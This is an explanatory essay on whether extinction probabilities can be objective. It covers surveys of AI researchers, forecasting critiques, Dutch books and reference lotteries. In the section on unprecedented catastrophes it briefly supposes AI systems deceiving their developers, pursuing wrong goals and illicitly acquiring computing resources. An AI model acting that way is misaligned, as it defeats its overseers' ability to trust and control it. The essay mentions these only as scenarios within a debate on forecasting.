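# Whether a probability of human extinction can be objective, and how ideal markets and logical induction might define a correct estimate

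## What an extinction estimate says and what would make it objective

An extinction estimate is a probability that humanity will die out, usually by a stated date. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) collects 67 published estimates of extinction and related disasters, covering 13 kinds of hazard. Researchers use such estimates to compare dangers and to argue about which deserve effort first. But human extinction has never happened, so there are no past cases to count, and if it did happen, nobody would be left to check the forecast. So it is unclear what would make an estimate right or wrong, and philosophers disagree on whether any single number can be the correct one.

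Published estimates vary widely. In March 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord put the risk over the next hundred years at one in six, or about 17%, and explained the figure in *#72* of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). In a large 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers answered one version of a question about how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. Their mean answer was 16.2% and their median was 5% (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). On the forecasting website Metaculus, the mean estimate for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5% in March 2026, with AI contributing about three of the five points, as Growiec and Prettner (2026) report in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Individual opinions vary much more. Growiec and Prettner list values of p(doom), the informal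 name for someone's probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

### What the numbers refer to

Some of this disagreement, and some of the apparent agreement, arises because the estimates are for different events. Ord's 17% and the researchers' 16% are nearly equal, but Ord's estimate covers any cause before a deadline, while the researchers' covers only AI and has no deadline.

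The events also differ in severity. Human extinction is the death of every human being. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, which some people may survive, and from permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses all meaningful influence over its future but may go on living, even in prosperity. They argue that extinction needs its own evidence. People live across the planet in very different conditions, so an argument for extinction has to explain why no group would survive and adapt.

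Ord's one in six is an estimate for existential catastrophe, which is a broader category than human extinction. He also dates a catastrophe from the point of no return, so it could fall within the century even if the last deaths came long afterwards. People can easily lose these details when they repeat the figure. Growiec and Prettner, for example, give it as the probability of human extinction by 2100, which narrows the event and moves the deadline about twenty years earlier.

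The Metaculus question *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) stood at 1% in October 2025, with about 1,800 forecasters. This is much lower than the 5% estimate, which also includes near-extinction. Part of the gap may arise because the 5% is a mean, which a few very high answers can raise a lot. The same thing happened in the survey of AI researchers, where the mean was more than three times the median.

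That survey also tests the effect of wording more directly, because its organisers randomly assigned respondents one of three versions of the question, as AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey explains. Adding "within the next 100 years" to the original question lowered the mean to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. A version about human inability to control advanced AI drew a mean of 19.4% and a median of 10%. This version should have drawn lower estimates than the original, because losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment. Its mean was instead about three percentage points higher than the original's, which is more than chance variation between groups of this size would usually produce.

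An estimate also depends on what the forecaster assumes people will do about the danger. Ord's estimate of one in six allows for the efforts he expects people to make. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it would be about one in three if humanity carried on mostly ignoring the risks, though he finds "business as usual" hard to define. Beard and colleagues generally read estimates as assuming that people keep up their present level of effort. Ord's one in six is therefore not directly comparable with estimates of that kind, and by his own reckoning the difference in assumptions changes the result by about a factor of two. Assumptions about technology matter at least as much. In mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked experts how likely it is that, by 2100, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of people within five years. The median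 expert gave 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

Some of the spread in estimates remains even when the questions match. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of close to a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were far lower when the question included example odds for other rare events. Estimates also depend on who is asked. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% on almost the same question to which AI researchers had answered 16.2%.

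### A die, rain, an asteroid and extinction

People who agree on the event can still mean different things by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) separates three main concepts. Evidential probability is the degree to which a body of evidence supports a claim, whatever anyone believes. Credence is a person's degree of belief in the claim, from 0 to 1. Chance is a probability that belongs to the world, whatever anyone believes. A fourth concept is frequency, the share of cases in which an event occurs. Some philosophers hold that chance is just frequency.

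All of these agree for a fair die. About a sixth of the rolls in a long series are threes, and each roll has a one-in-six chance of being a three. A person who knows the die is fair has evidence for a probability of one in six, and will normally have that credence.

Tomorrow happens only once, so a forecaster who gives a one-in-six probability of rain cannot be reporting how often it rained across many tomorrows, as the statistician Steven Stern (2023) points out in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction*. Her number is a credence based on measurements and meant to fit them. Frequency becomes relevant only when someone compares many of her forecasts with the weather that followed.

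The asteroid 2024 YR4 shows the difference between evidential probability and chance. NASA's *Dark Skies Bring New Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4, Lower Impact Probability* (2025) reports a 3.1% probability on 18 February 2025 that the asteroid would hit the Earth in December 2032, and a 1.5% probability the next day. Further observations cut it to 0.004%, according to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat*. Astronomers start with a wide region where the asteroid could be on the possible impact date, and each night of observation shrinks it. As long as the Earth stays inside the region, it fills a growing share of it, so the probability rises even though the asteroid's path hasn't changed, as Richard Moissl of the European Space Agency explained to CBS News. Once the region no longer includes the Earth, the probability falls sharply. If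 gravity had already settled whether the asteroid would hit, the chance was close to 0 or 1 all along, and the 3.1% measured how strongly the evidence available that day supported an impact.

Human extinction as a whole has no observed frequency, though a few of its possible causes have something close to one. Stern cites Jean-Marc Salotti's estimate, based on the record of impacts on the Moon, of about a 1 in 300 million chance of an extinction-level asteroid strike in the next century. Ord puts extinction by asteroid at 1 in a million, so careful estimates can differ by a factor of 300 even here. Ord also makes a broader argument about natural risks. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries, and if natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each, the probability of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. Natural risk must therefore be far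 below 1% a century. Beard and colleagues describe a difficulty with this kind of reasoning. Only a species that survived can look back at its record, so the record would contain no extinction even if the danger had been great. The argument also does not cover engineered pandemics or advanced AI, which earlier centuries did not face. Ord attributes most of his total risk to these two, with 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 for AI.

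That leaves chance, credence and evidential probability. There may be an objective chance of extinction this century, if the outcome is not already determined, but nobody knows how to measure it. Ord presents his own number as a credence. He told Wiblin and colleagues that the numbers in his table are "my own subjective estimates" and that readers of his book need not feel compelled to accept them.

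### Senses of "objective"

Ord's book gives a similar warning, which the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes: "Don't take these numbers to be completely objective." What this warning implies depends largely on what "objective" means here.

A probability may be objective because it is true of the world whatever anyone thinks. A radium atom has a probability of roughly 0.0004 of decaying within a year, and it had that probability before anyone knew about radium. An extinction estimate would be objective in this way if it matched the actual chance of extinction. Few people claim that their estimates do. Among people who treat probability as a personal degree of belief, the strictest deny that such chances exist. People who think extinction has no usable probability can accept that a chance exists but object that nobody could find out what it is.

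A weaker claim is that the evidence leaves every reasonable person with the same number. NASA's 3.1% was close to objective in this sense. Someone who had the same observations, used the same orbital mechanics and insisted on 40% would have made a mistake. Philosophers who think that evidence fixes the right probability claim this kind of objectivity for extinction estimates too. Those who treat the estimate as a personal degree of belief deny it, because they think two people with the same evidence can hold different credences without either being wrong, as long as each person's credences are consistent with one another. Sceptics about usable probabilities also deny it, because they think the evidence is too thin to single out a number. The dispute matters more for extinction than for most subjects, because the evidence is sparse and the estimate therefore depends heavily on the prior, the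 probability held before that evidence comes in. Beard and colleagues note that the choice of prior is usually relatively unimportant when evidence is plentiful.

An estimate can also be objective in the way a good weather service's forecasts are, because it comes from a public rule that has survived tests. Publishing the rule lets anyone check the arithmetic, but the estimate is still only as objective as the rule's inputs. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on influenza would start a pandemic, which came from the same simple model but were more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Growiec and Prettner calculate P(doom) from four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives, that it takes over, that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start, and that goals which don't conflict at first go wrong later and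 nobody can correct them. Setting all four to 50% gives a P(doom) of 19%. Other inputs, which Growiec and Prettner chose to illustrate published opinions, give results from 0.01% to 95%.

Two proposals would give an estimate this third kind of objectivity without letting any one person choose the inputs. One defines the correct estimate as the price in an ideal market, an imagined prediction market without the limits on money, information, traders or time that distort real prices. The other uses the price from a logical inductor, a sequence of prices on sentences that no efficient trading strategy can exploit. Neither proposal requires its price to equal a chance. The support for them also differs from the support for a weather service's forecasts. Nobody has run an ideal market, so the case for it depends on real markets that resemble it, while the case for a logical inductor rests on mathematical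 proofs.

### Shares, calibration and scoring rules

Both proposals rely on reading a price as a probability. A share is a contract worth $1 if a stated claim is true and nothing otherwise. Suppose shares in rain tomorrow sell for 20 cents and a trader's credence in rain is 30%. A share is worth 30 cents to her on average, so she expects to gain by buying. A trader whose credence is 10% expects to gain by selling. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. If they balance at 24 cents, people read that price as a probability of 24%. This reading assumes that traders have the money to back their opinions and that a dollar is worth as much to them in one outcome as in the other. An ordinary share in extinction violates the second assumption, because nobody would be alive to collect on it.

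A forecaster is well calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that it rains after about a sixth of her one-in-six forecasts and half of her 50% forecasts. In a town where it rains one day in six, someone who says "one in six" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Stern therefore distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to rank more and less likely events correctly. He sees no basis for thinking that Ord's numbers are well calibrated, because checking them would require observed outcomes and there are hardly any.

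A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability once the outcome is known, and a good one rewards both qualities. The Brier score, in its simplest form, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it stays dry. If 70% is her real credence, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she announced 100% instead, she would expect 0.30, and if she announced 50%, she would get 0.25 whatever happened. Her expected score is best when she announces her real credence, so she has a reason to be honest.

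The same formula works poorly for extinction. If people are still alive in 2100, a forecaster who said 1% will score 0.0001 and one who said one in six will score about 0.028. But survival is only about 1.2 times as probable under the first estimate as under the second, so it would be weak evidence of which forecaster had judged the risk better. If people are not alive, nobody will compute a score. A forecaster who cares only about points can therefore predict survival at no risk to her record, and Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that Metaculus forecasts are probably too optimistic for this reason.

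## The view that extinction has no usable probability

Some critics, most of whom have AI in mind, think that people should not use a probability of extinction, or at least should not base decisions on one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the point that a probability needs justification. If they announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, people would ask for their evidence. They think a forecaster has basically three ways to persuade a skeptic: induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or an appeal to her own judgement. They argue that all three fail for extinction from AI.

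### Induction, deduction and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of crashing by counting past crashes among similar drivers, who form the reference class. This works well when the process behind the past cases closely resembles the one behind the new case. Narayanan and Kapoor put coin tosses at the reliable end of a spectrum. Car accidents come next, where the choice of data might shift an estimate by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. Political events are harder to estimate, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock defends induction from past cases even for these. No country had left the eurozone by 2015, but a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency.

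Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the difference is one of degree, but they place extinction from AI far beyond anything on Tetlock's list. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these indicates how likely someone is to build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

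Deduction needs a reliable model instead of past cases. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds. He can do this because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel, and the only thing he doesn't know is which bust contains it. Real events can rarely be modeled so neatly, but Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for one extinction risk, asteroid impact. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how frequency falls as energy rises, so they can extrapolate to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can then use nuclear test data and physics to work out how much energy would throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide.

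There is no model of extinction from AI comparable to the one for asteroid impacts. Some researchers estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need by assuming that it would need as much as the brain, and then assuming a figure for the brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find these assumptions much shakier than the ones about asteroids. Even a perfect estimate of the computing power wouldn't show whether people would lose control of the system.

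The remaining possible basis for a probability is the forecaster's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that this is an independent source of support. They argue that a good judgement still needs past cases or a theory behind it, and that calling it subjective only lets the forecaster avoid explaining it. They point to a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) debate existential risks for months. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid them for persuading others. Their written reasons contained stories about how AI might or might not kill everyone, but hardly any quantitative models.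 A strong record on forecasting elections doesn't show whom to believe either, because extinction is so unlike an election.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that a careful forecaster has to allow for the possibility that her model is wrong. She can't calculate that probability from the model itself, so her final number is always partly a guess. This argument also applies outside AI. Salotti's estimate of 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level asteroid is probably smaller than the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation, so by this standard even the best-founded extinction estimate is partly a guess. It is still far better supported than any estimate for AI, but the difference is again one of degree.

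### The choice of reference class

The difficulty with induction is an old problem in the philosophy of probability. Suppose that 2% of the drivers in a quiet village crash each year, and that 10% of 19-year-old men nationwide do. A 19-year-old man who lives in the village belongs to both groups, so his estimated risk is 2% or 10%, depending on which group is counted. An insurer with millions of records can look at young men in quiet villages, and later insurance claims will show whether this narrower group predicts crashes better.

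For extinction from AI, the gap is much wider and no later claims will arrive. If AI is one more new technology, the record suggests a risk close to zero, since people have invented thousands of technologies and none has wiped out humanity. But AI might also count as a more capable rival. The nearest precedents may then be the other human species, such as the Neanderthals, that were alive when modern humans spread across the world. All of them died out, which suggests a risk close to 100%, though researchers still disagree about why they did. Each description fits AI in some respects, and the records alone don't show which respects matter.

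Treating probabilities as degrees of belief does not remove the problem. According to Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, the philosopher Alan Hájek has argued that the problem affects every interpretation of probability, because anyone who gives a number to a one-off event must first decide what kind of event it is. A forecaster can weight several classes, but she must then justify the weights, and for AI they come mostly from judgement.

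### What the survival record can bound

Frequencies help much more with natural risks. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) derives explicit limits from the survival argument that Ord uses. If natural causes have a constant probability r of ending humanity in any year, the probability of surviving 200,000 years is (1 − r)^200,000. If r is 1 in 14,000, that probability is less than one in a million, so a rate that high is almost incompatible with humanity's survival. If r is 1 in 87,000, it is about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower. These limits are roughly 0.7% and 0.1% a century.

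The choice of reference class also matters here. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, which goes back about two million years, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 0.01% a century. But natural risk is low with either class. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also found their limits consistent with the extinction rates of other mammals. They considered whether the record might mislead because only survivors can look back at it, and judged this unlikely to change the result much.

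Like Ord's argument, these limits do not cover human-made risks, which are too recent. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the same arithmetic, an extinction risk of 2.8% a year would still have left a one in ten probability of surviving that long, so the method shows only that the annual risk is probably below 2.8%. A risk of 2.8% a year adds up to about 94% over a century, so the limit rules out almost none of the estimates that people disagree about. The method also assumes a constant risk, which is a fair approximation for asteroids over long periods but a poor one for a technology that changes every year.

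### The Popperian objection

Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg object to the numbers for a more basic reason. They host the podcast *Increments*, have research backgrounds in machine learning and statistics, and follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that knowledge grows when people propose explanations and try to refute them. In *Is P(doom) meaningful?*, a debate on the podcast Doom Debates in November 2024, the host Liron Shapira asked them for their P(doom). Chugg said his number would be a hunch that changed from day to day, and that he wouldn't defend it or bet on it. Shapira then asked about the chance of humanity dying out or being "reduced to cavemen" within a century from any cause, and Masrani would not say whether it was more than one in a million.

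People who hold this view think a probability needs data. In *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, Masrani explains that any working statistical system has to count something, whether real measurements or simulated ones. On this view, a number that no data constrain only measures how confident the speaker feels. Masrani is not objecting to Bayesian statistics, which he has used in his own research. His example is Ord's starting point for AI risk, the expert community's view that there is about a one in two chance of AI outperforming humans at almost every task within the century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too, and that he puts the chance at 0.00001%. He argues that nobody learns anything from this exchange because neither side has offered a reason.

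Masrani also holds that a single event, such as a war between North and South Korea in the next ten years, has no objective probability, because there is nothing to count. He thinks forecasting is especially hopeless when the outcome depends on knowledge people don't yet have. Malthus's prediction of mass starvation failed for this reason, and Masrani puts forecasts about superintelligent AI in the same group. Volcanic eruptions are different, because they presumably don't depend on what people learn, and geologists can count past eruptions.

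Masrani and Chugg therefore object strongly to Ord's table, which lists AI alongside volcanoes and asteroids, and to his combining all the risks into one total. They say that "probability" means different things in different rows, so nobody should compare or combine the rows. Ord can answer that he presents every row as a credence, and a credence can draw on good or poor data. But Masrani and Chugg are still right that a reader who sees only the table can't tell which rows are well supported.

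Masrani and Chugg prefer explanations to probabilities. Chugg imagines one person who puts the chance of nuclear annihilation within 50 years at 1 in 10 and another who puts it at 1 in 50. They will ask each other why and start talking about arsenals, alliances and incentives. He thinks everything useful comes from this conversation, and a new number at the end adds nothing. The notes to their episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* quote a similar point from Michael Story, who has written about forecasting. He says a government facing a new disease wants to know how the virus is likely to spread and how to stop it, rather than just a percentage for future case numbers.

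They also think people can make decisions this way. Masrani's method is to think up possible actions, criticise each one, look for better ones and choose whichever survives the criticism best. When a friend asked whether to quit his job, Masrani suggested part-time work or a leave of absence, which a calculation limited to quitting and staying would have missed. When he applied the method to AI, he wrote that his first decision, to do nothing, had not survived criticism from people worried about the risk, and that the most defensible choice was to devote time and resources to it. By the 2024 debate he was much more dismissive of the risk, but his earlier view shows that someone can refuse to give a probability and still want action.

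### Probabilities for one-off events

These objections support different conclusions, and critics often fail to distinguish them. When Shapira asked about the next century, Masrani called it a "meaningless question" and added that he didn't think anyone could know the probability. These claims can't both be right, because a meaningless question has no answer that anyone could fail to know. Narayanan and Kapoor make neither claim. They largely accept that people can give probabilities to unique events, and they don't object to extinction forecasts as an academic activity. They conclude only that the estimates are too weakly supported to justify public policy.

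Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* answers the charge that such probabilities are meaningless. Everyone understands an expert who says that people are very unlikely to reach Mars by 2050. But people are also very unlikely to reach Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by then, and these outcomes are not equally unlikely. Percentages express the differences more clearly than a growing list of adverbs.

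Alexander's other main argument concerns Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters. If they gave a 17% probability that Joe Biden would be impeached, that number would have advantages over 38%, even though nobody could rerun his presidency to check it. The team is well calibrated, and an oil trader who used its numbers would do better in the long run than one who used random ones. Alexander says that anyone who denies this is a real probability can call it a "shmrobability", but should still treat it exactly like a probability.

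This is a good reply to Masrani's claim about single events, because one number for an unrepeatable event can be better than another even if no physical chance lies behind it. The reply works less well for extinction. Cosmos Institute accepts that the 17% is useful, because the forecasters have used the same number for many other events, but finds no comparable set of events for extinction. An estimate of 30% would be consistent with both survival and extinction, so Cosmos Institute concludes that such a number gives no information about the world.

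But a claim can have a meaning even if no outcome would test it. Someone who gives extinction a 30% probability is saying that she finds it as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with three red balls and seven white ones. That is definite enough to agree or disagree with. Masrani and Chugg accept something close to this, since Masrani is willing to rate the strength of a belief on a ten-point scale. He objects only to calling the rating a probability and calculating with it. This leaves a much narrower dispute about whether strengths of belief should follow the rules of probability.

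Masrani and Chugg have a stronger point about ignorance. Alexander thinks that a person who knows nothing about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%, the same probability she would give for a fair coin landing heads. They find it absurd for one number to mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". Alexander replies that people can ask how much evidence lies behind a number, but that doesn't help someone who reads it in a headline. The 50% also depends on how the person divides up the possibilities. If she lists extinction from AI, extinction from something else and survival, and treats them as equally likely, AI gets one third. However, Alexander's argument does not depend on this case, because he thinks nobody is that ignorant. People know that most technologies don't destroy the world and that AI is more dangerous than a trivial invention. He gives a 20% probability that AI will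 destroy all humans before 2100.

### A collision without precedent

People who claim that the probability of extinction is meaningful but unknowable usually argue from the lack of precedent. A reader's comment on the essay *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities* describes a hypothetical case that weakens this argument. Intelligent aliens live on an Earth-sized planet that no meteor has ever hit. Through their telescopes, they see a Moon-sized object heading straight for them at high speed. They have no past collisions to count, but they know enough physics and geology to work out that they will probably all die. It would be strange for them to call the probability of their extinction unknowable.

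The essay accepts the point about the aliens but argues that AI is different. The aliens have no precedent, but they know the mechanism because they have learned about gravity and rock from their other observations. Reasonable scientists using that knowledge would reach nearly the same estimate. With AI, people disagree about the mechanism. Some expect AI systems to deceive their developers and pursue the wrong goals, while others expect institutions to keep AI safe. If both theories fit everything that has happened so far, the evidence leaves each side's prior unchanged. The commenter thinks this underrates the evidence, and that an ideally patient reasoner could settle the matter using what people already know about algorithms, economics and politics.

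This exchange removes the simplest argument for unknowability, since an unprecedented event can still have a well-supported probability. It leaves open how much present evidence can settle about AI. Even on the essay's account, the disagreement need not last. Rival camps could agree in advance on a warning sign, such as an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources, and on what it would mean. Observations would then move both sides' estimates in the same direction. If that is possible, the probability of extinction from AI is poorly known today but not unknowable.

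### The Challenger launch and the burden of proof

Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion about policy still stands after these replies, because it depends on a view about legitimate government rather than on the probability being meaningless or unknowable. They hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On this view, a government that stopped companies from releasing AI models openly would owe them a justification for that burden, and an expert's feeling that the risk is 10% would not count as one.

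The philosopher Huw Price takes nearly the opposite view of who has to provide the justification. His *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had made the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, fail. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had foreseen the danger and spent hours the day before the launch arguing for a delay. NASA officials objected, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management later told the inquiry that it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, reported that engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

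Price uses the case to answer people who say that AI risk has no objective probabilities. He argues that the engineers had no large statistical trials either, so AI risk differs only in degree. Risk managers routinely work with imprecise and contested probabilities based on experts' qualitative judgements, and they have no alternative because doing nothing is also a choice.

The comparison shows that people sometimes have to act on poor estimates, and that ignoring them can be disastrous. It does less to support any particular estimate for extinction. Price himself notes that the engineers had an unusually clear claim to expertise, since they had designed the part that failed. Shuttle flights also repeat, so people can use a loss to check earlier estimates, which no one could do after extinction. Challenger was lost on the programme's 25th mission. The probability of at least one loss in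 25 flights is about 22% if the risk per flight is 1 in 100, but only 0.025% if it is 1 in 100,000, so the accident was strong evidence for the engineers' figure.

The deeper disagreement is about whether a false alarm or a missed danger is worse. Price cites the philosopher Heather Douglas, who contrasts emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, with criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price wants governments to treat the risk of extinction as emergency rooms treat a possible heart attack. Narayanan and Kapoor's standard for restricting AI is closer to a court's standard for convicting someone. The choice between these approaches depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so more accurate probabilities would not settle it.

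Price suggests that even a very low probability of extinction should be taken seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he treats this rate as a crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that almost any frightening scenario will exceed a limit that low if no evidence is required. Price answers that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny, but this assumes that those estimates are credible, which Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

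Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism also limits what they can claim themselves. If the evidence is too weak to support an estimate of 10%, it is also too weak to show that the risk is below 1 in 10 million. They partly allow for this by recommending policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a judgement about the probability of the same kind of event and needs the same kind of support they ask of others.

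## The view that an extinction probability is a personal degree of belief

Subjective Bayesians set a weaker requirement for a probability than Narayanan and Kapoor do. They treat it as a credence, which a person can have whether or not she can justify it to anyone else. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed this view in the 1920s. The American statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known mathematical form in 1954. All three held that a person's choices reveal her credences. In the strictest version of the view, usually attributed to de Finetti, a person's credences only have to be consistent with one another.

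### Coherence and the Dutch book

The simplest way to infer someone's credence from her choices is to find the price at which she would as willingly buy as sell a share that pays $1 if the event happens. If that price is 51 cents, her credence is 51%. Suppose, as in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, that she gives this price both for a share in rain tomorrow and for a share in no rain. A bookmaker can then sell her both shares for $1.02. Exactly one will pay, so she gets back $1 and loses two cents whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss in this way is called a Dutch book.

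De Finetti called a person's credences coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against her, which is a set of bets that she considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. A Dutch book is always possible if her betting prices break the rules of probability, but not if they obey them, with some restrictions on which bets count. It isn't obvious why the possibility of a Dutch book should worry her. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, she can refuse to bet, and she would be certain to gain if she and the bookmaker swapped sides. Ramsey and de Finetti both regarded incoherence as a kind of inconsistency. On this reading, her mistake is to value a guaranteed dollar at, say, $1.02, whether or not she loses money by it.

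The threat of a certain loss is even stranger when one share pays out if humans go extinct by 2100 and the other pays out if they survive. She loses two cents as before if humanity survives, but after extinction no one is left to settle the bets or bear the loss. If she had instead sold both shares at 49 cents each, she could have spent the 98 cents before extinction and would never have had to pay out the dollar. The theorem concerns bets that people place and settle, so her loss is certain only if humanity survives.

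A person who gives extinction and survival 51% each is still inconsistent, even though betting prices fail to measure her credence. De Finetti himself had doubts about bets, partly because a bookmaker gives people reasons to hide their real opinions. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that de Finetti never meant bets to define a credence, only to measure one the person already has. If so, someone can have a credence in extinction that no bet would reveal, and the problem is to find a better way to measure it.

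### The reference lottery and the genie's wheel

We can also measure someone's credence by comparing the event with a lottery whose odds everyone accepts, instead of asking her for a price. Suppose she can choose between $100 if it rains tomorrow and $100 if she draws a red ball from an urn of 100 balls. She may prefer to bet on rain if five balls are red, and on the urn if 80 are. If she has no preference when 30 are red, her credence in rain is 30%. Both bets have the same prize, so her wealth and dislike of risk don't affect the result.

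This reference lottery still fails for extinction if the prize is money. An expert could spend $100 won from the urn but not $100 paid after everyone is dead, so she would choose the urn even if it held only one red ball. In *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012) show more generally that an expert's existing stake in an event can distort the credence she appears to reveal, whether the method uses lotteries, scoring rules or promissory notes.

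A thought experiment from 2026 measures a person's credence in doom without using money. A genie offers to spin a wheel that will settle the fate of the world, with a stated chance p of doom and a chance 1 − p of a good outcome. The person can accept the spin or leave the world on its present course. Nearly everyone would spin if p were 0 and refuse if p were 1, and anyone who would spin at one value of p should also spin at any lower one. The person is indifferent at some value in between, and that value is her credence in doom.

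Let q be her credence, G the value she places on the good outcome and B the value she places on the bad one. She values the present course at qB + (1 − q)G and the wheel at pB + (1 − p)G, so the wheel is better by (q − p)(G − B). As long as she thinks doom is worse than the good outcome, by any amount, this is positive whenever p is less than q. Someone with a credence of 5% would accept the wheel at 4% and refuse it at 6%. Yudkowsky, whose published figure is above 95%, should accept it even at 90%, and LeCun, whose figure is below 0.01%, should refuse it at 0.1%.

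Nobody needs to collect anything afterwards, because she chooses while she is alive and cares about the outcome itself. "Doom" can mean human extinction or existential catastrophe, as long as it means the same thing on the wheel as on the present course.

The wheel also makes it somewhat harder to refuse to give a number. If the genie offered Masrani a wheel with a one-in-a-million chance of doom, he would have to accept or decline. But a person can be forced to choose without having a precise credence. She might be sure that she would spin at 1% and refuse at 20%, but have no settled preference in between.

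### What can distort the answer

The algebra assumes that both options lead to the same good and bad outcomes. Suppose a win on the wheel guarantees a splendid future, while survival on the present course would probably bring a more ordinary one. Someone values extinction at 0, the splendid future at 1 and the ordinary one at 0.8, and her credence in extinction is 10%. The present course is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to her, so she will accept the wheel at any chance of extinction up to 28%, almost three times her credence. Differences in timing can lower the chance she accepts. If a losing spin kills everyone today, and she expects extinction on the present course to take decades, she will demand better odds before she spins. To avoid both problems, the genie would have to promise that winning and losing the spin bring the same mixtures of futures that she expects from survival and extinction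 on the present course.

Economists call this problem state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of something to a person depends on which outcome occurs. *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) develops a case that the economist Robert Aumann put to Savage in private correspondence. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and he thinks each result equally likely. If her death would halve his enjoyment of money, a dollar won if she dies is worth half as much to him as one won if she lives. An observer would then infer from his bets that he gives her death a probability of one third. If her death would leave him indifferent to money, the observer would infer a probability of zero. In both cases his preferences would satisfy all of Savage's conditions, so the observer could not detect the error from his bets.

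A money bet on extinction resembles the second case. The wheel avoids the difficulty because it determines which outcome occurs, whereas a bet pays a prize within an outcome. Even if nothing would matter to Mr Smith after his wife's death, he would accept a wheel with a 40% chance of killing her in place of the operation, and refuse one with a 60% chance. State-dependent utility is a problem here only if survival is better, or extinction worse, under one option than under the other.

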